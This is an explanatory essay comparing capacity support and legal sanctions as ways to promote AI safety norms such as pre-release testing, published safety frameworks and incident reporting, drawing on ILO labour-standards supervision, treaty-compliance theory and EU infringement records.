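# Capacity support and legal sanctions as ways to spread AI safety norms

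## What AI safety norms are and how promotion differs from sanction

An AI safety norm is an expectation about how companies and governments should handle dangerous artificial intelligence, whether or not it is written into law. A government can try to get other countries or foreign companies to follow such a norm in two broad ways. It can provide capacity support, which is the money, training, equipment and expert advice they need to be able to comply. Or it can rely on legal sanctions, which are penalties that a rule sets for breaking it, such as fines or the loss of trade benefits. A government can do both, and several instruments fit neither description well.

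AI safety norms are only a few years old, so there is little direct evidence about which approach works for them. Older fields offer more evidence, especially labour standards, because governments have argued since 1919 over whether to persuade or punish countries that fall short of them.

### Three norms and whom they address

Three norms recur in company promises and in policy debates about AI. The first is that developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. The second is that developers publish a safety framework, a document setting out how they will evaluate, monitor and control their most advanced models. The third is that developers report serious incidents to a public authority. This norm has several parts, and the country indicators in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance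 2026* (2026) separately list an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and the coverage of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

The framework norm has the clearest history. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each promised to publish a framework describing how it measures risks, which risks it would regard as intolerable and how it would keep risks below that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep it below the threshold. In 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included frameworks from ten of the 16. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents.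 Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frameworks that differ in how they define thresholds, how often developers run evaluations, and whether the planned response extends beyond pausing development to deleting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). An update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's capabilities to the harm it might cause, which leaves their risk thresholds implicit.

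Testing before release ran into a different problem. The UK had a government body willing to do it, but that body lacked access to most of the models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, though some now use other names.

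Many governments have no testing body, so they could not use early access to a model, and their officials have no training in how to read an incident report. Punishing such a government for failing to test would make little sense. Governments with an institute but no large developer at home can test whatever companies choose to show them. A few governments, above all those of the United States and China, host frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and can bind them by law. The developers have to run the tests, write the frameworks and file the reports themselves, since nobody else has the model before release, and a training grant would do little for them.

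### From training to fines

The instruments available form a rough scale of pressure.

| Instrument | What happens | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and expert advice | One country's testers teach another's officials to evaluate models | Promotion |
| Grants and equipment | A donor pays for staff or computing power | Promotion |
| Reporting | A government or company describes, at set times, what it has done | Promotion |
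| Inspection | Outsiders check that account against the facts | Between |
| Listing | The inspecting body names the countries that failed, and banks, buyers or other governments react | Between |
| Loss of market access | A country bars a product, cuts its quota or raises its tariff | Sanction |
| Fine | A regulator charges the rule-breaker money | Sanction |

Promotion means advancing a norm through capacity support, reporting, dialogue and publicity, without penalties. Inspection goes further because it produces a finding that others can act on. Listing relies on others acting on such findings. Foreign banks may become unwilling to do business with a listed country, even though the body that publishes the list imposes no penalties.

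The order is only approximate. A listing that leads banks to avoid a country can cost it far more than a modest fine. Reporting moves closer to sanction once the law imposes fines for failing to report. Market access is permission to sell in a country, or to do so at lower tariffs or in larger quantities. An importing country can offer more of it as a reward for following a norm and withdraw it as a penalty. An exporter that has built its factories around the lower tariff may see little difference between losing a reward and being penalized.

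In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched an AI organisation that would use most of this scale. It would set safety standards, help states implement them and possibly monitor whether they did. The mildest form of monitoring would be self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive form would resemble the existing checks on countries' rules for money laundering, aviation and shipping. In the most intrusive form, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, somewhat as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. To draw in reluctant states, they suggested offering money and technical help, giving participants access to AI technology or computing power, and restricting imports of AI from countries the organisation had not certified.

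These instruments are all hard to judge from the outside because compliance differs from effect. Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever caused it. Effect is the change that the rule or programme caused, compared with what would have happened without it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Sanctions probably explain this partly, but all five already had frameworks in 2025, and several developers revised theirs that year, so some of the new text might have appeared anyway. The index also found that the fuller frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

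A related idea is depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. The idea also applies to companies. OpenAI had adopted its framework the year before Seoul, so the promise to publish one required it to change almost nothing. Even full compliance with a shallow promise may therefore have no effect.

### Why labour is a useful comparison

A country that raises its labour standards alone may fear that competitors with lower standards will undercut it. The ILO (International Labour Organization) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and workers set labour standards. Its founders wrote in its 1919 constitution that a nation that fails to adopt humane conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs. Menashe (2026), in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters*, treats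 this as a collective action problem. Governments may well prefer decent protection for workers, but competition for trade and investment gives them short-term reasons not to enforce it. A common standard helps if each government can expect the others to keep to it. Menashe argues that cooperation also needs reliable monitoring and enforcement, because the temptation to defect persists after everyone has agreed.

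The size of the danger is open to doubt. The ILO's *Rules of the game* (2019), an official guide to its standards, makes the same argument for a level playing field but adds that there is little evidence that countries which ignore labour standards are more competitive. The ILO has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, both claims can be true, since a government may act on the fear of being undercut even if the actual loss would be small.

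The same fear exists in AI. Ho and colleagues warned that the geopolitical rewards of AI may make states unwilling to regulate it adequately, and noted that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing has the same worry about its rivals. Capacity support does not remove this worry, because a government or company that has learned to test well can still fall behind while it waits for the results.

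### How the ILO supervises its standards

The founders of the ILO faced a choice that designers of AI agreements also face. Strict enforcement would deter states from joining, while soft enforcement would attract many members but leave the organisation to rely on influence. The founders discussed trade sanctions, including measures against particular products made in breach of a convention. Historians disagree about whether the original constitution included such sanctions, according to *Fundamental labour standards and the shift from international to transnational labour law* (van Thiel, 2025). Historians who believe sanctions were included agree that members never used them. Others believe sanctions were left out, partly for fear that penalties would lead to fewer or less ambitious conventions.

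The ILO developed a system of reports and questions instead. Each of its 187 member states sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual International Labour Conference, where all four vote separately. The Conference adopts conventions, which are treaties, and non-binding recommendations by a two-thirds majority. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, or formally accept it as law for themselves. Governments must submit each new convention to the competent national authority, normally parliament, within a year, but parliament can reject it.

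A country that ratifies an ILO convention must report on what it has done to apply it, every three years for the conventions that the ILO ranks as most important and every six years for the rest. Employers' and workers' organisations receive copies of the reports and may add their own comments. The Committee of Experts, a group of 20 independent jurists, reads the reports, sends technical questions to the government privately and publishes its comments on more fundamental problems. The following June, the Conference Committee on the Application of Standards, which includes governments, employers and workers, selects about two dozen of the published comments and invites the governments concerned to answer in person. It may recommend a change in the law, a visit by ILO officials or technical assistance.

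In June 2026 the Conference Committee discussed cases from 23 countries and held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar, according to Turkey's Ministry of Labour and Social Security in *Within the framework of the 114th International Labour Conference* (2026). In its closing statement, *ILC114* (2026), the European Union regretted that two governments had insisted on a vote on the conclusions about them. The custom is consensus, and one of the two had insisted on a vote for the third time. Another government had not made itself available at its scheduled time.

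Reporting, dialogue, publicity and help are all forms of promotion. The one stronger step is Article 33 of the ILO Constitution, which lets the organisation recommend measures against a country that ignores the findings of an ILO inquiry. By its own count, the Committee of Experts has recorded more than 3,000 cases since 1964 in which a country changed its law or practice after the committee's comments. The number is impressive, but it measures compliance, and the count alone does not show how many of those changes would have happened anyway.

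Van Thiel notes that the share of due reports that governments submitted fell from 95% in 1957 to about 70% in 2009 and less than 70% in 2019. This is partly because more members have ratified more conventions, and many struggle with the paperwork. Others would rather avoid the experts' scrutiny. Officials in Geneva cannot tell from a missing report whether a ministry is overworked and needs help or is evasive and needs pressure.

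### Where AI differs from labour

Labour standards have to reach 187 governments and, through them, employers of every size, while AI safety norms for now concern a small group of developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025. A group this small is easier to monitor, but each refusal matters more. In June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193, on work arranged through digital platforms such as delivery apps, by 406 votes to 8. The US government voted against it and is unlikely to ratify it, according to the National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). The convention can still protect delivery riders in the countries that ratify it, whereas an AI testing treaty without the United States or China would miss many of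 the models it was meant to cover.

Convention No. 193 also shows how slowly the ILO moves. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) recounts that the ILO's Governing Body put the subject on the agenda in 2023 and that two rounds of negotiation followed in 2025 and 2026. A convention normally enters into force a year after two countries ratify it, so this one would take effect in mid-2027 at the earliest, and the first national reports would come later. Ho and colleagues observed that frontier AI models were outdated and widely available by the next year, so a three-year reporting cycle would miss whole generations of models.

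The ILO's minimum wage standards are a partial answer to this. They require each country to create a system for setting its own minimum wage, so the figure can change without a new treaty. An AI norm could similarly require regular testing by a competent body and let that body set the danger thresholds.

The harm differs as well. Failures of labour protection can kill many people, as the factory fires in Pakistan and Bangladesh in 2012 and the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in 2013 did, with more than 1,500 deaths in total. But the victims were in those buildings, and the governments responsible for the buildings could act before the next disaster. People anywhere can misuse an AI model released in one country, and Ho and colleagues doubted that a state's own regulation could protect it from models developed elsewhere. The ILO has time to spend ten years persuading a government to amend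 its labour code. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a fine on its developer may deter the next company, but it comes too late to protect people from that epidemic.

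## Finding out why a norm is not followed

The ILO's difficulty in interpreting a missing report arises with any norm. A government or company that breaks a norm may be unable to follow it, unsure what it requires, or unwilling to follow it. These problems call for different responses. Money and training help an official who lacks them, and an explanation helps one who has misread the rule. A visit from an adviser rarely gives a minister who has decided to break the rule enough reason to change that decision.

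A wrong guess about why a ministry is not following a norm does harm either way. If the ministry is struggling to comply, a fine leaves it with less money to do the job. Giving a grant to a ministry that is evading the norm lets it delay for another year.

In the 1990s, international lawyers and political scientists argued over why states usually fail to comply with treaties. The management school thought that states had difficulty complying even when they meant to, and recommended helping them, while the enforcement school thought that states were tempted to break the rules, and recommended penalties.

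### The case for help

The best-known statement of the management view is *On Compliance*, by the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993). They assumed that states generally try to keep their treaties. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so they follow the established rule. States also help write the treaties they sign, and they can decline to sign one that harms them. Finally, officials mostly accept that they should obey the law.

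Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can prove this assumption, or the opposite one that states keep promises only when it suits them. They asked how one should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They preferred their own assumption because it draws attention to causes of failure that diplomats can do something about.

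One of the three such causes they named is ambiguity. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences required each country to place its early-warning radars along the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border. Some observers thought the earlier American silence had encouraged this, so a vague rule can also let a government test what other parties will tolerate.

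Another cause is weak capacity. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, since only states run such tests. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide is harder to keep. The pollution comes from power stations and cars, so the government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and make private companies obey them. Some states struggle even to report. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, obliged its members to report how much of these chemicals they consumed. Four years later only about half had fully done so. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help.

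The last cause is time, since a treaty may require changes that take an economy years to make. A check in any one year can therefore mislead. Negotiators often allow for this by starting with modest requirements and adding more later. In the first ozone convention, in 1985, governments mainly agreed to cooperate on research. The Montreal Protocol then required them to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it entirely by then.

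Chayes and Chayes matched remedies to these causes: better ways of settling what a rule means, technical and financial assistance, and enough openness for governments to see what others are doing. They also described how diplomats tell an honest failure from a deliberate one. Other governments ask the suspect to explain itself, examine the explanation, and offer to remove whatever obstacle it names. This process clears governments that have a real difficulty. A government that has run out of excuses must either comply or defy the rule openly, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. Soviet officials, for example, at first insisted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

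That took years of argument, sometimes between the leaders themselves. The United States had also made progress on later arms agreements conditional on the answer, so persuasion was not the only influence. Chayes and Chayes accepted that pressure has a place in flagrant cases, and noted that Japan joined a moratorium on whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. They thought such cases were rare.

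### The reply: easy treaties are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply and that penalties are seldom used, but disputed the conclusion that penalties are seldom needed. They compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who cuts the budget for orchestra rehearsals and then counts the wrong notes at concerts. She finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras without rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

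States choose which treaties to sign. If they expect trouble enforcing a demanding agreement, they may sign an undemanding one and then keep it. A high rate of compliance may therefore reflect how little the treaty requires.

Downs and colleagues used a model of two trading countries to show why depth should matter. Without a treaty, each country charges a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other cuts. The treaty requires the same cut from both. If one country cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods, and both go back to high tariffs. The countries value a benefit in the next period at 95% of the same benefit now (a discount factor of 0.95, or an interest rate of about 5%).

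A country considering whether to cheat compares one period of extra gain with the treaty benefits it will then lose. It keeps its word if

gain from one period of cheating ≤ (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ) × benefit of the treaty per period

where *n* is the number of periods of punishment. For two periods, the sum in brackets is about 1.85. If the punishment never ends, it is 19.

With the payoffs that Downs and colleagues set out in an appendix, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Larger cuts are harder to sustain because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The gain rises with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples it. At a cut of 37.19%, one period of cheating is worth as much as all the future benefits of the treaty together, so even the threat of abandoning the treaty can't sustain a deeper cut.

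The 37.19% depends on the payoffs chosen for the example, but two implications are more general. First, the punishment has to be at least as large as the cheat's gain, regardless of how much the cheating harms others. Second, slower detection weakens the punishment's effect. In the model, a cheat benefits for only one period before the other side reacts. If detection took longer, the same punishment would support only a smaller cut.

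### How well the reply holds up

The history of arms control fits the argument fairly well. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing numbers. The next one would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Governments had little reason to cheat on limits like these. Trade agreements did become more demanding, and their members also strengthened enforcement. When they created the World Trade Organization (WTO), they ended the losing side's power to block a ruling.

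Downs and colleagues also listed violations that are hard to explain by confusion or poverty. The Washington naval treaty, signed after the First World War, let the great powers convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Two American carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, and a shortage of officials does not explain the excess. In fisheries, rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their catches saw little point in restraining their own fleets while others ignored the rules.

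Both schools cited oil tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954, international rules limited how much oily water a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored them. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with oil. Nearly all owners complied, although the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes stressed that an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. The two changes came together, so this case doesn't show how much each contributed. Probably both were necessary, since ports can detain ships only for breaches they can detect, and owners can ignore an inspector who has no power over them.

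The enforcement argument also has weak points. American and Soviet leaders agreed on deep cuts in nuclear weapons around the end of the Cold War without providing for penalties. Downs and colleagues replied that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what Moscow wanted, so the cuts were less deep than they looked. That is plausible, but the same reply could explain away any deep agreement without penalties, which makes the theory hard to refute. Depth could also lead to enforcement rather than the reverse, because governments that trust one another enough to merge their markets may be more willing to accept a court.

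Downs and colleagues conceded that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They favoured enforcement anyway, because policymakers know how to apply a penalty but have little idea how to change what another country wants.

The model's most important assumption here is that every state is able to comply. This is nearly true for tariffs, because a government can change a tariff by changing its own law, but it is often false for sulphur dioxide. If a government has no inspectors and no control over its power stations, the threat of punishment may never reduce emissions. The model explains how to deter a government that is able to comply, so someone still has to find out whether a particular government is.

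### Evidence from the European Union

The European Union (EU) is a better test than most treaties because its members face the same laws and a central body records their breaches. Many of these laws are directives, which each country must turn into national law, normally within two years. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) uses the record of breaches to argue that both schools are partly right.

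Governments tend to say that a failure was beyond their control, so Tallberg used a strict test. He counted a government as unable to comply only if it could not secure compliance by its own decision, for example because the constitution gave a regional parliament authority over the matter. Even if ministers claimed to be unable, he counted them as unwilling if they could have decided to comply but feared an industry lobby.

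Finland was regarded as a case of inability to comply. When it joined the EU in 1995, the Åland Islands kept their own legislative powers, so Finland could not report a directive as fully carried out until the islands had acted too. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened 290 proceedings against Finland in 1996. After Finland reached an arrangement with the islands, the number fell to 44 in 1999. A fine might have sped up the talks, but the obstacle was the division of powers between Finland and the islands.

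Spain's failure to carry out EU rules on air pollution had a different cause. The rules followed the German approach, so Germany had almost nothing to change, while Spanish authorities faced a costly overhaul of their system and refused. The same directive required a far deeper change from Spain than from Germany, much as Downs and colleagues would expect.

Tallberg called the EU's response a "management-enforcement ladder", with four steps:

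1. The EU tries to prevent breaches. It pays poorer regions to adjust, gives new members extra time, and publishes guidance on unclear rules.
2. The Commission monitors what governments do, relying heavily on complaints from citizens and companies.
3. It opens a legal case against a suspected offender, with a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion setting out the breach, and finally a referral to the European Court of Justice.
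4. If a government ignores the court's judgment, the court can impose a fine for each day of delay.

Most cases end early. Of 15,577 proceedings against 12 member states between 1978 and 2000, 38% reached a reasoned opinion and 11% reached the court. These figures alone do not prove that the ladder works, because some governments were just late and would have passed the law anyway, and the Commission chooses which cases to pursue.

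The introduction of fines is more informative. Before 1993, if a country ignored a judgment, the court could only declare it in breach again, and the number of ignored judgments grew. Between 1997 and 2000 the Commission proposed fines in 21 cases, of between €6,000 and €264,000 a day. Governments gave way in all but one, which concerned waste dumping in Crete. France settled one case 11 years after the judgment. The Commission had also tightened its other procedures that decade, so the fines may not explain all of the change, but more than a decade of help and legal argument had not been enough to make France comply.

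Other organisations would find the ladder hard to copy. EU governments almost never bring cases against one another because they fear retaliation. They rely instead on the Commission, which opened more than 800 cases a year on average. The WTO has no equivalent body to bring cases, and its members brought about 30 a year.

Börzel, Hofmann and Panke (2009), in *Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments*, asked which countries settle early and which hold out. They analysed 5,181 cases against the same 12 states from 1978 to 1999. They measured administrative quality by whether officials' pay depends on performance, whether officials lack permanent tenure, and whether the state advertises its vacancies. They measured power by the size of a country's economy and how often its votes could decide the outcome in the Council, where ministers adopt EU laws.

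Countries with efficient administrations had fewer cases that reached the court, and Börzel and colleagues concluded that good administration helps governments avoid and overcome involuntary breaches. Greater voting power was associated with more cases reaching the court and, in one version of the analysis, with longer cases. Countries with that power can wait out the proceedings. Denmark and the Netherlands, with good administrations and few votes, did well throughout. Italy, with a weak administration and many votes, had the worst record. Greece had few votes, so its poor record suggested that weak administration was the cause, while France seemed to hold out because it had the voting power to do so.

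Power and capacity mattered separately. Börzel and colleagues expected good administration to reduce the effect of power, but found no robust evidence that it did. If it doesn't, training a powerful country's officials will not make its government less stubborn. However, the study is limited as a diagnosis because it infers motives from the characteristics of whole countries, and its models explain less of the variation as cases approach the final stages, where stubbornness should matter most.

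Börzel's later book, *Why Noncompliance* (2021), extends the record to more than 13,300 violations up to 2019. She finds that breaches have declined since the mid-1990s, even though the EU gained many members with weak administrations. The timing does not match improvements in detection, punishment or assistance, so it would be wrong to credit the decline to fines or training. She argues that breaches fell because newer EU laws mostly amend older ones and are therefore easier to follow.

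### Two conditions for compliance

Leaving aside misunderstandings, this evidence reduces to two conditions, and an actor complies if it meets both.

An actor meets the ability condition if it has the resources compliance requires, including money, skilled staff and equipment. A government also needs the legal authority to act. As in Tallberg's test, political difficulty does not count as inability, so a minister who could comply but fears how voters will react still meets the condition.

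The incentive condition is that breaking the rule does not pay:

gain from breaking the rule < (chance of detection × penalty) + loss of reputation

Suppose a company would earn $10 million by releasing a product a month early without a required test. The fine is $50 million, but the regulator catches only one offender in ten, so the expected fine is $5 million. If the company also expects to lose $2 million from damage to its reputation, the expected cost of breaking the rule is $7 million, which is less than the $10 million gain. If the regulator catches one offender in five, the expected cost rises to $12 million, and the company is better off running the test. Doubling the fine would raise the expected cost by the same amount, provided the company could pay it and believed that the regulator would collect.

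Assistance mainly affects the ability condition, and sanctions mainly affect the incentive condition. Assistance also affects incentives, because an actor that breaks a rule avoids the expense of complying, and cheaper compliance makes a breach less tempting. Sanctions do less for ability. A penalty can push a government to put existing funds toward compliance, but it cannot quickly produce trained staff.

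An unclear rule affects both conditions. The actor has to spend time and legal fees working out what to do, and a regulator finds it harder to prove a breach. Clarifying the rule is usually cheap, so it makes sense to do that before paying for assistance or threatening a fine. An actor that fails the ability condition today may meet it in three years.

The two schools differ mainly over whether ability or incentive is usually missing. Chayes and Chayes expected most governments to have enough incentive to comply without penalties, because they had agreed to the rule and cared about their standing. Downs and colleagues assumed governments were able to comply and asked what happens as the gain from cheating grows. Both failures are common in the EU, sometimes within one country.

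An actor can also cause its own inability to follow a norm. A government that does not want to inspect factories can leave its inspectorate without a budget and then say it cannot afford inspections. Outside funding can test this claim, because if the inspectors are hired and the inspections still do not happen, a lack of money was not the obstacle.

### Diagnosing governments and AI developers

A government without a testing body fails the ability condition for any norm that requires it to test. Before offering help, a donor should find out whether the government lacks staff, computing power, or the legal right to demand access to a model. The obstacle may also lie outside the government. In early 2024, most of the leading developers had not given the UK's testers access to their models, and training more testers would not have changed that.

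A government might still not follow a safety norm after a donor gives it the ability to do so. If it hopes to attract a developer's data centre, for example, it has a reason to be lenient with that developer's models. The donor could check for this by lending a testing team for one model and seeing whether officials act on an unwelcome result.

Frontier developers already have testers and computing power. Smaller firms also seem able to write safety frameworks, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists frameworks from Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. When a company with comparable resources publishes no framework, a shortage of staff is not a convincing explanation.

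The more likely problem is competition, which may lead developers to break a norm they sincerely want. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut, so when one developer weakens its standards, others have a market incentive to follow. A developer may skip a test because it hopes to get ahead of its rivals, or because it fears that they will skip the test and leave it behind. A penalty that applies to all developers eases the fear, because each can expect the others to run the test too, but it must still be large enough to outweigh the hope of a lead.

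Ambiguity makes this harder to judge. Under voluntary commitments, developers define what counts as safe, interpret the results and decide whether they have met their own standard. The Reagan administration also judged its own compliance in the 1980s, as Chayes and Chayes recount. It wanted to develop missile defences in space without breaching the treaty that restricted them, so it set up a legal unit to check each planned test against a set of internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret and no Soviet lawyer had agreed to them. The United States would probably not have accepted the same arrangement from the Soviet Union. A developer's internal review can likewise be honest and still fail to convince outsiders.

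Outsiders can look for several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Points to unable | Points to unsure | Points to unwilling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar work | The actor fails at that too | It succeeds where the rules are clear | It does the work when there is money in it |
| Offer of help | It accepts and improves | It asks what the rule means and corrects itself | It refuses, or accepts and changes nothing |
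| Timing | Failures are steady | Failures stop once guidance appears | Failures cluster around rivals' launches |
| Records | They show empty posts and small budgets | They show a consistent reading of the rule | The actor withholds them |

No single row is decisive. An unwilling actor has a reason to claim that it is unable, because it may then get a grant instead of a fine. Budgets, staff lists and dated test logs are therefore better evidence than the actor's explanations. For a developer, the most useful record would list the start and end dates of each safety test alongside the planned and actual release dates, over several models. If the developer's testing team grew while its tests got shorter, and the tests were shortest just after a rival's release, competition is the best explanation. If the team ran every test it had and still missed a danger that nobody knows how to test for,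 a fine would achieve little, but money for research might help.

Some help is useful even to a rich developer. If public researchers found a way to do a month's testing in a week, the developer would gain much less by skipping the testing.

The governments that host frontier developers are the hardest to influence from outside. Their officials are already capable, so training adds little, and they are powerful enough to withstand considerable pressure. Börzel and colleagues' finding about voting power in the EU applies only loosely to the United States or China, but it gives no reason to expect either to yield quickly to a modest foreign penalty.

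Finding out why a norm is not followed also takes time. After a reasoned opinion, the average EU case lasted between about one year in Portugal and two in Italy. If a regulator took that long to establish why a developer skipped a test, the model it was investigating would be outdated. A regulator or donor can gather much of the evidence in advance by asking for staffing, budgets and testing plans when a government or developer first accepts the norm, before there is a breach to explain.

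## Promoting and funding a standard in the ILO

The ILO has mostly treated bad working conditions as a result of countries lacking the ability to improve them. Since the Second World War it has sent advisers to draft labour codes, train inspectors, and strengthen unions and employers' associations. It combines this help with reports and public questioning, which de Wet, in *Governance through Promotion and Persuasion*, describes as peer pressure and shaming. A government that does not mind looking bad can ignore that pressure.

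### Advisers after 1945

Before the Second World War, the ILO mainly wrote conventions. From the late 1940s, former colonies began to join. Their labour ministries were new and had few trained officials, and a convention on factory inspection is of little use to a ministry without inspectors. Under David Morse, who led the ILO from 1948 to 1970, advice and training became a large part of its work.

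By the mid-1970s the ILO's regular budget, which members fund through their dues, covered only a small part of this assistance. The United Nations Development Programme paid for most of the rest and used the ILO as its agent. Today dues pay for the conferences, supervisory committees and permanent staff, while voluntary donors still pay for much of the field work and usually choose its purpose.

### The trade dispute of the 1990s

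After the Cold War, trade expanded quickly, and Western shoppers learned that children had made some of the cheap goods they bought. Unions and some rich governments wanted a "social clause", a rule that would make access to world markets depend on respect for labour rights. Many developing countries saw this as protectionism, and employers opposed it too.

The United States had already tried a regional version. In 1993 the Clinton administration needed votes in Congress for the North American Free Trade Agreement, so it negotiated a side agreement on labour. *The 1998 ILO Declaration* (Bellace, 2016) recounts that the drafters had 173 ILO conventions to choose from but no agreed list of the most important ones. They wrote their own list of 11 principles.

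The attempt to extend this worldwide failed. *Trade Policy and Labour Standards* (Howse, 2005) notes that the ILO's own Governing Body suspended discussion of trade sanctions in 1995. In December 1996, trade ministers meeting in Singapore refused to write labour rights into WTO rules. They declared their support for core labour standards and named the ILO as the competent body to deal with them, but without trade sanctions to enforce them.

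Michel Hansenne, then the ILO's director-general, had been preparing for this. In 1994 he picked out seven conventions as the core of the ILO's work. The following year, 117 heads of state and government endorsed the four groups of rights behind them at a UN summit in Copenhagen. The employers' side then proposed a formal declaration. Employers may have preferred a statement of principle to a trade penalty, as many governments did. In *The ILO's Role in Global Governance*, Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker describe a non-binding text as a politically easy way for states to accept the principles before they were ready to ratify the conventions.

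The remaining arguments were about how closely the ILO would follow up and whether the text would forbid protectionist uses of labour standards. Neither point was settled in late May 1998, days before the Conference opened, according to *Draft Declaration on Core Labour Standards* (Raghavan, 1998). The final text included a clause against protectionist use. On 18 June the Conference adopted the Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work with no votes against and 43 abstentions. The demand for trade sanctions had failed, but it probably helped to produce this agreement. It also helped to bring in funding, since several rich countries saw paying for assistance as the next best thing to sanctions.

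### How the Declaration works

The Declaration originally covered only freedom to form unions and bargain collectively, and an end to forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work. Hansenne wanted a list that every group in the ILO could accept, so he left out wages, working hours and safety. Exporting countries feared a longer list would take away their trade advantage. The Conference added a safe and healthy working environment to the list in 2022.

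Every member must respect these principles, whether or not it has ratified the conventions behind them. The legal argument is that a country accepts the principles by joining, because they follow from the ILO's constitution. Hansenne could therefore assure governments that the Declaration imposed nothing new. Since the early 1950s, the ILO had used the same argument to justify examining complaints about union rights against countries that had not ratified the relevant conventions.

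A principle is much less exact than a convention. The Declaration calls for the effective abolition of child labour. Convention 138, the treaty on the minimum age for work, normally sets that age at 15, lets poorer countries begin at 14, and requires 18 for dangerous jobs. A country that has not ratified the convention must still pursue the abolition of child labour but is not bound by these minimum ages.

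Governments that have not ratified a core convention report every year on the principle behind it, describing their law and practice and, if they wish, the help they need. According to *Promotion of compliance with decent labour standards through policy transfers* (Rychly, 2013), all 48 governments that owed a report for 2012 sent one. On union rights and bargaining alone, 26 governments asked for assistance, including those of China, India and Viet Nam. Governments are much less reliable in reporting on conventions they have ratified. The difference suggests that ministries are more willing to describe their problems to someone who may pay to solve them. It is not a fair test of which kind of report works better, because the yearly reports are fewer and can lead to an offer of money.

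The Declaration also commits the ILO to helping its members and to seeking outside money for that help. Donors gave generously, and the ILO sometimes had trouble spending the money. The notes to *Governance through Promotion and Persuasion* attribute this difficulty partly to slow recruitment.

### Did it weaken binding law?

The international lawyer Philip Alston is the Declaration's best-known critic. His essay *'Core Labour Standards' and the Transformation of the International Labour Rights Regime* (Alston, 2006), first published in 2004, objects that the Declaration relied on principles instead of rights, separated those principles from the conventions that defined them, left implementation to goodwill, spread responsibility among many bodies that answered to nobody in particular, and accepted promotion as the most that anyone could expect. In related work with a co-author, which Bellace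 quotes, Alston warned that multinational companies and trade groups would decide for themselves what each right required.

Brian Langille, a Canadian labour lawyer, replied in the *European Journal of International Law* (2005). He thought Alston was comparing the Declaration with a system of binding law that had never worked as described. Governments had always chosen which conventions to ratify, and the ILO had relied on persuasion afterwards. Langille also defended the short list of core rights on principle, arguing that workers who are free to organise and bargain can use those rights to press for better pay and hours themselves.

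Langille was right about the old system. Long before 1998, it already had the weakness that Alston feared. Baccaro and Mele (2012), in *Pathology of Path Dependency?*, calculated that conventions adopted since 1960 had on average fewer than 13 ratifications after five years.

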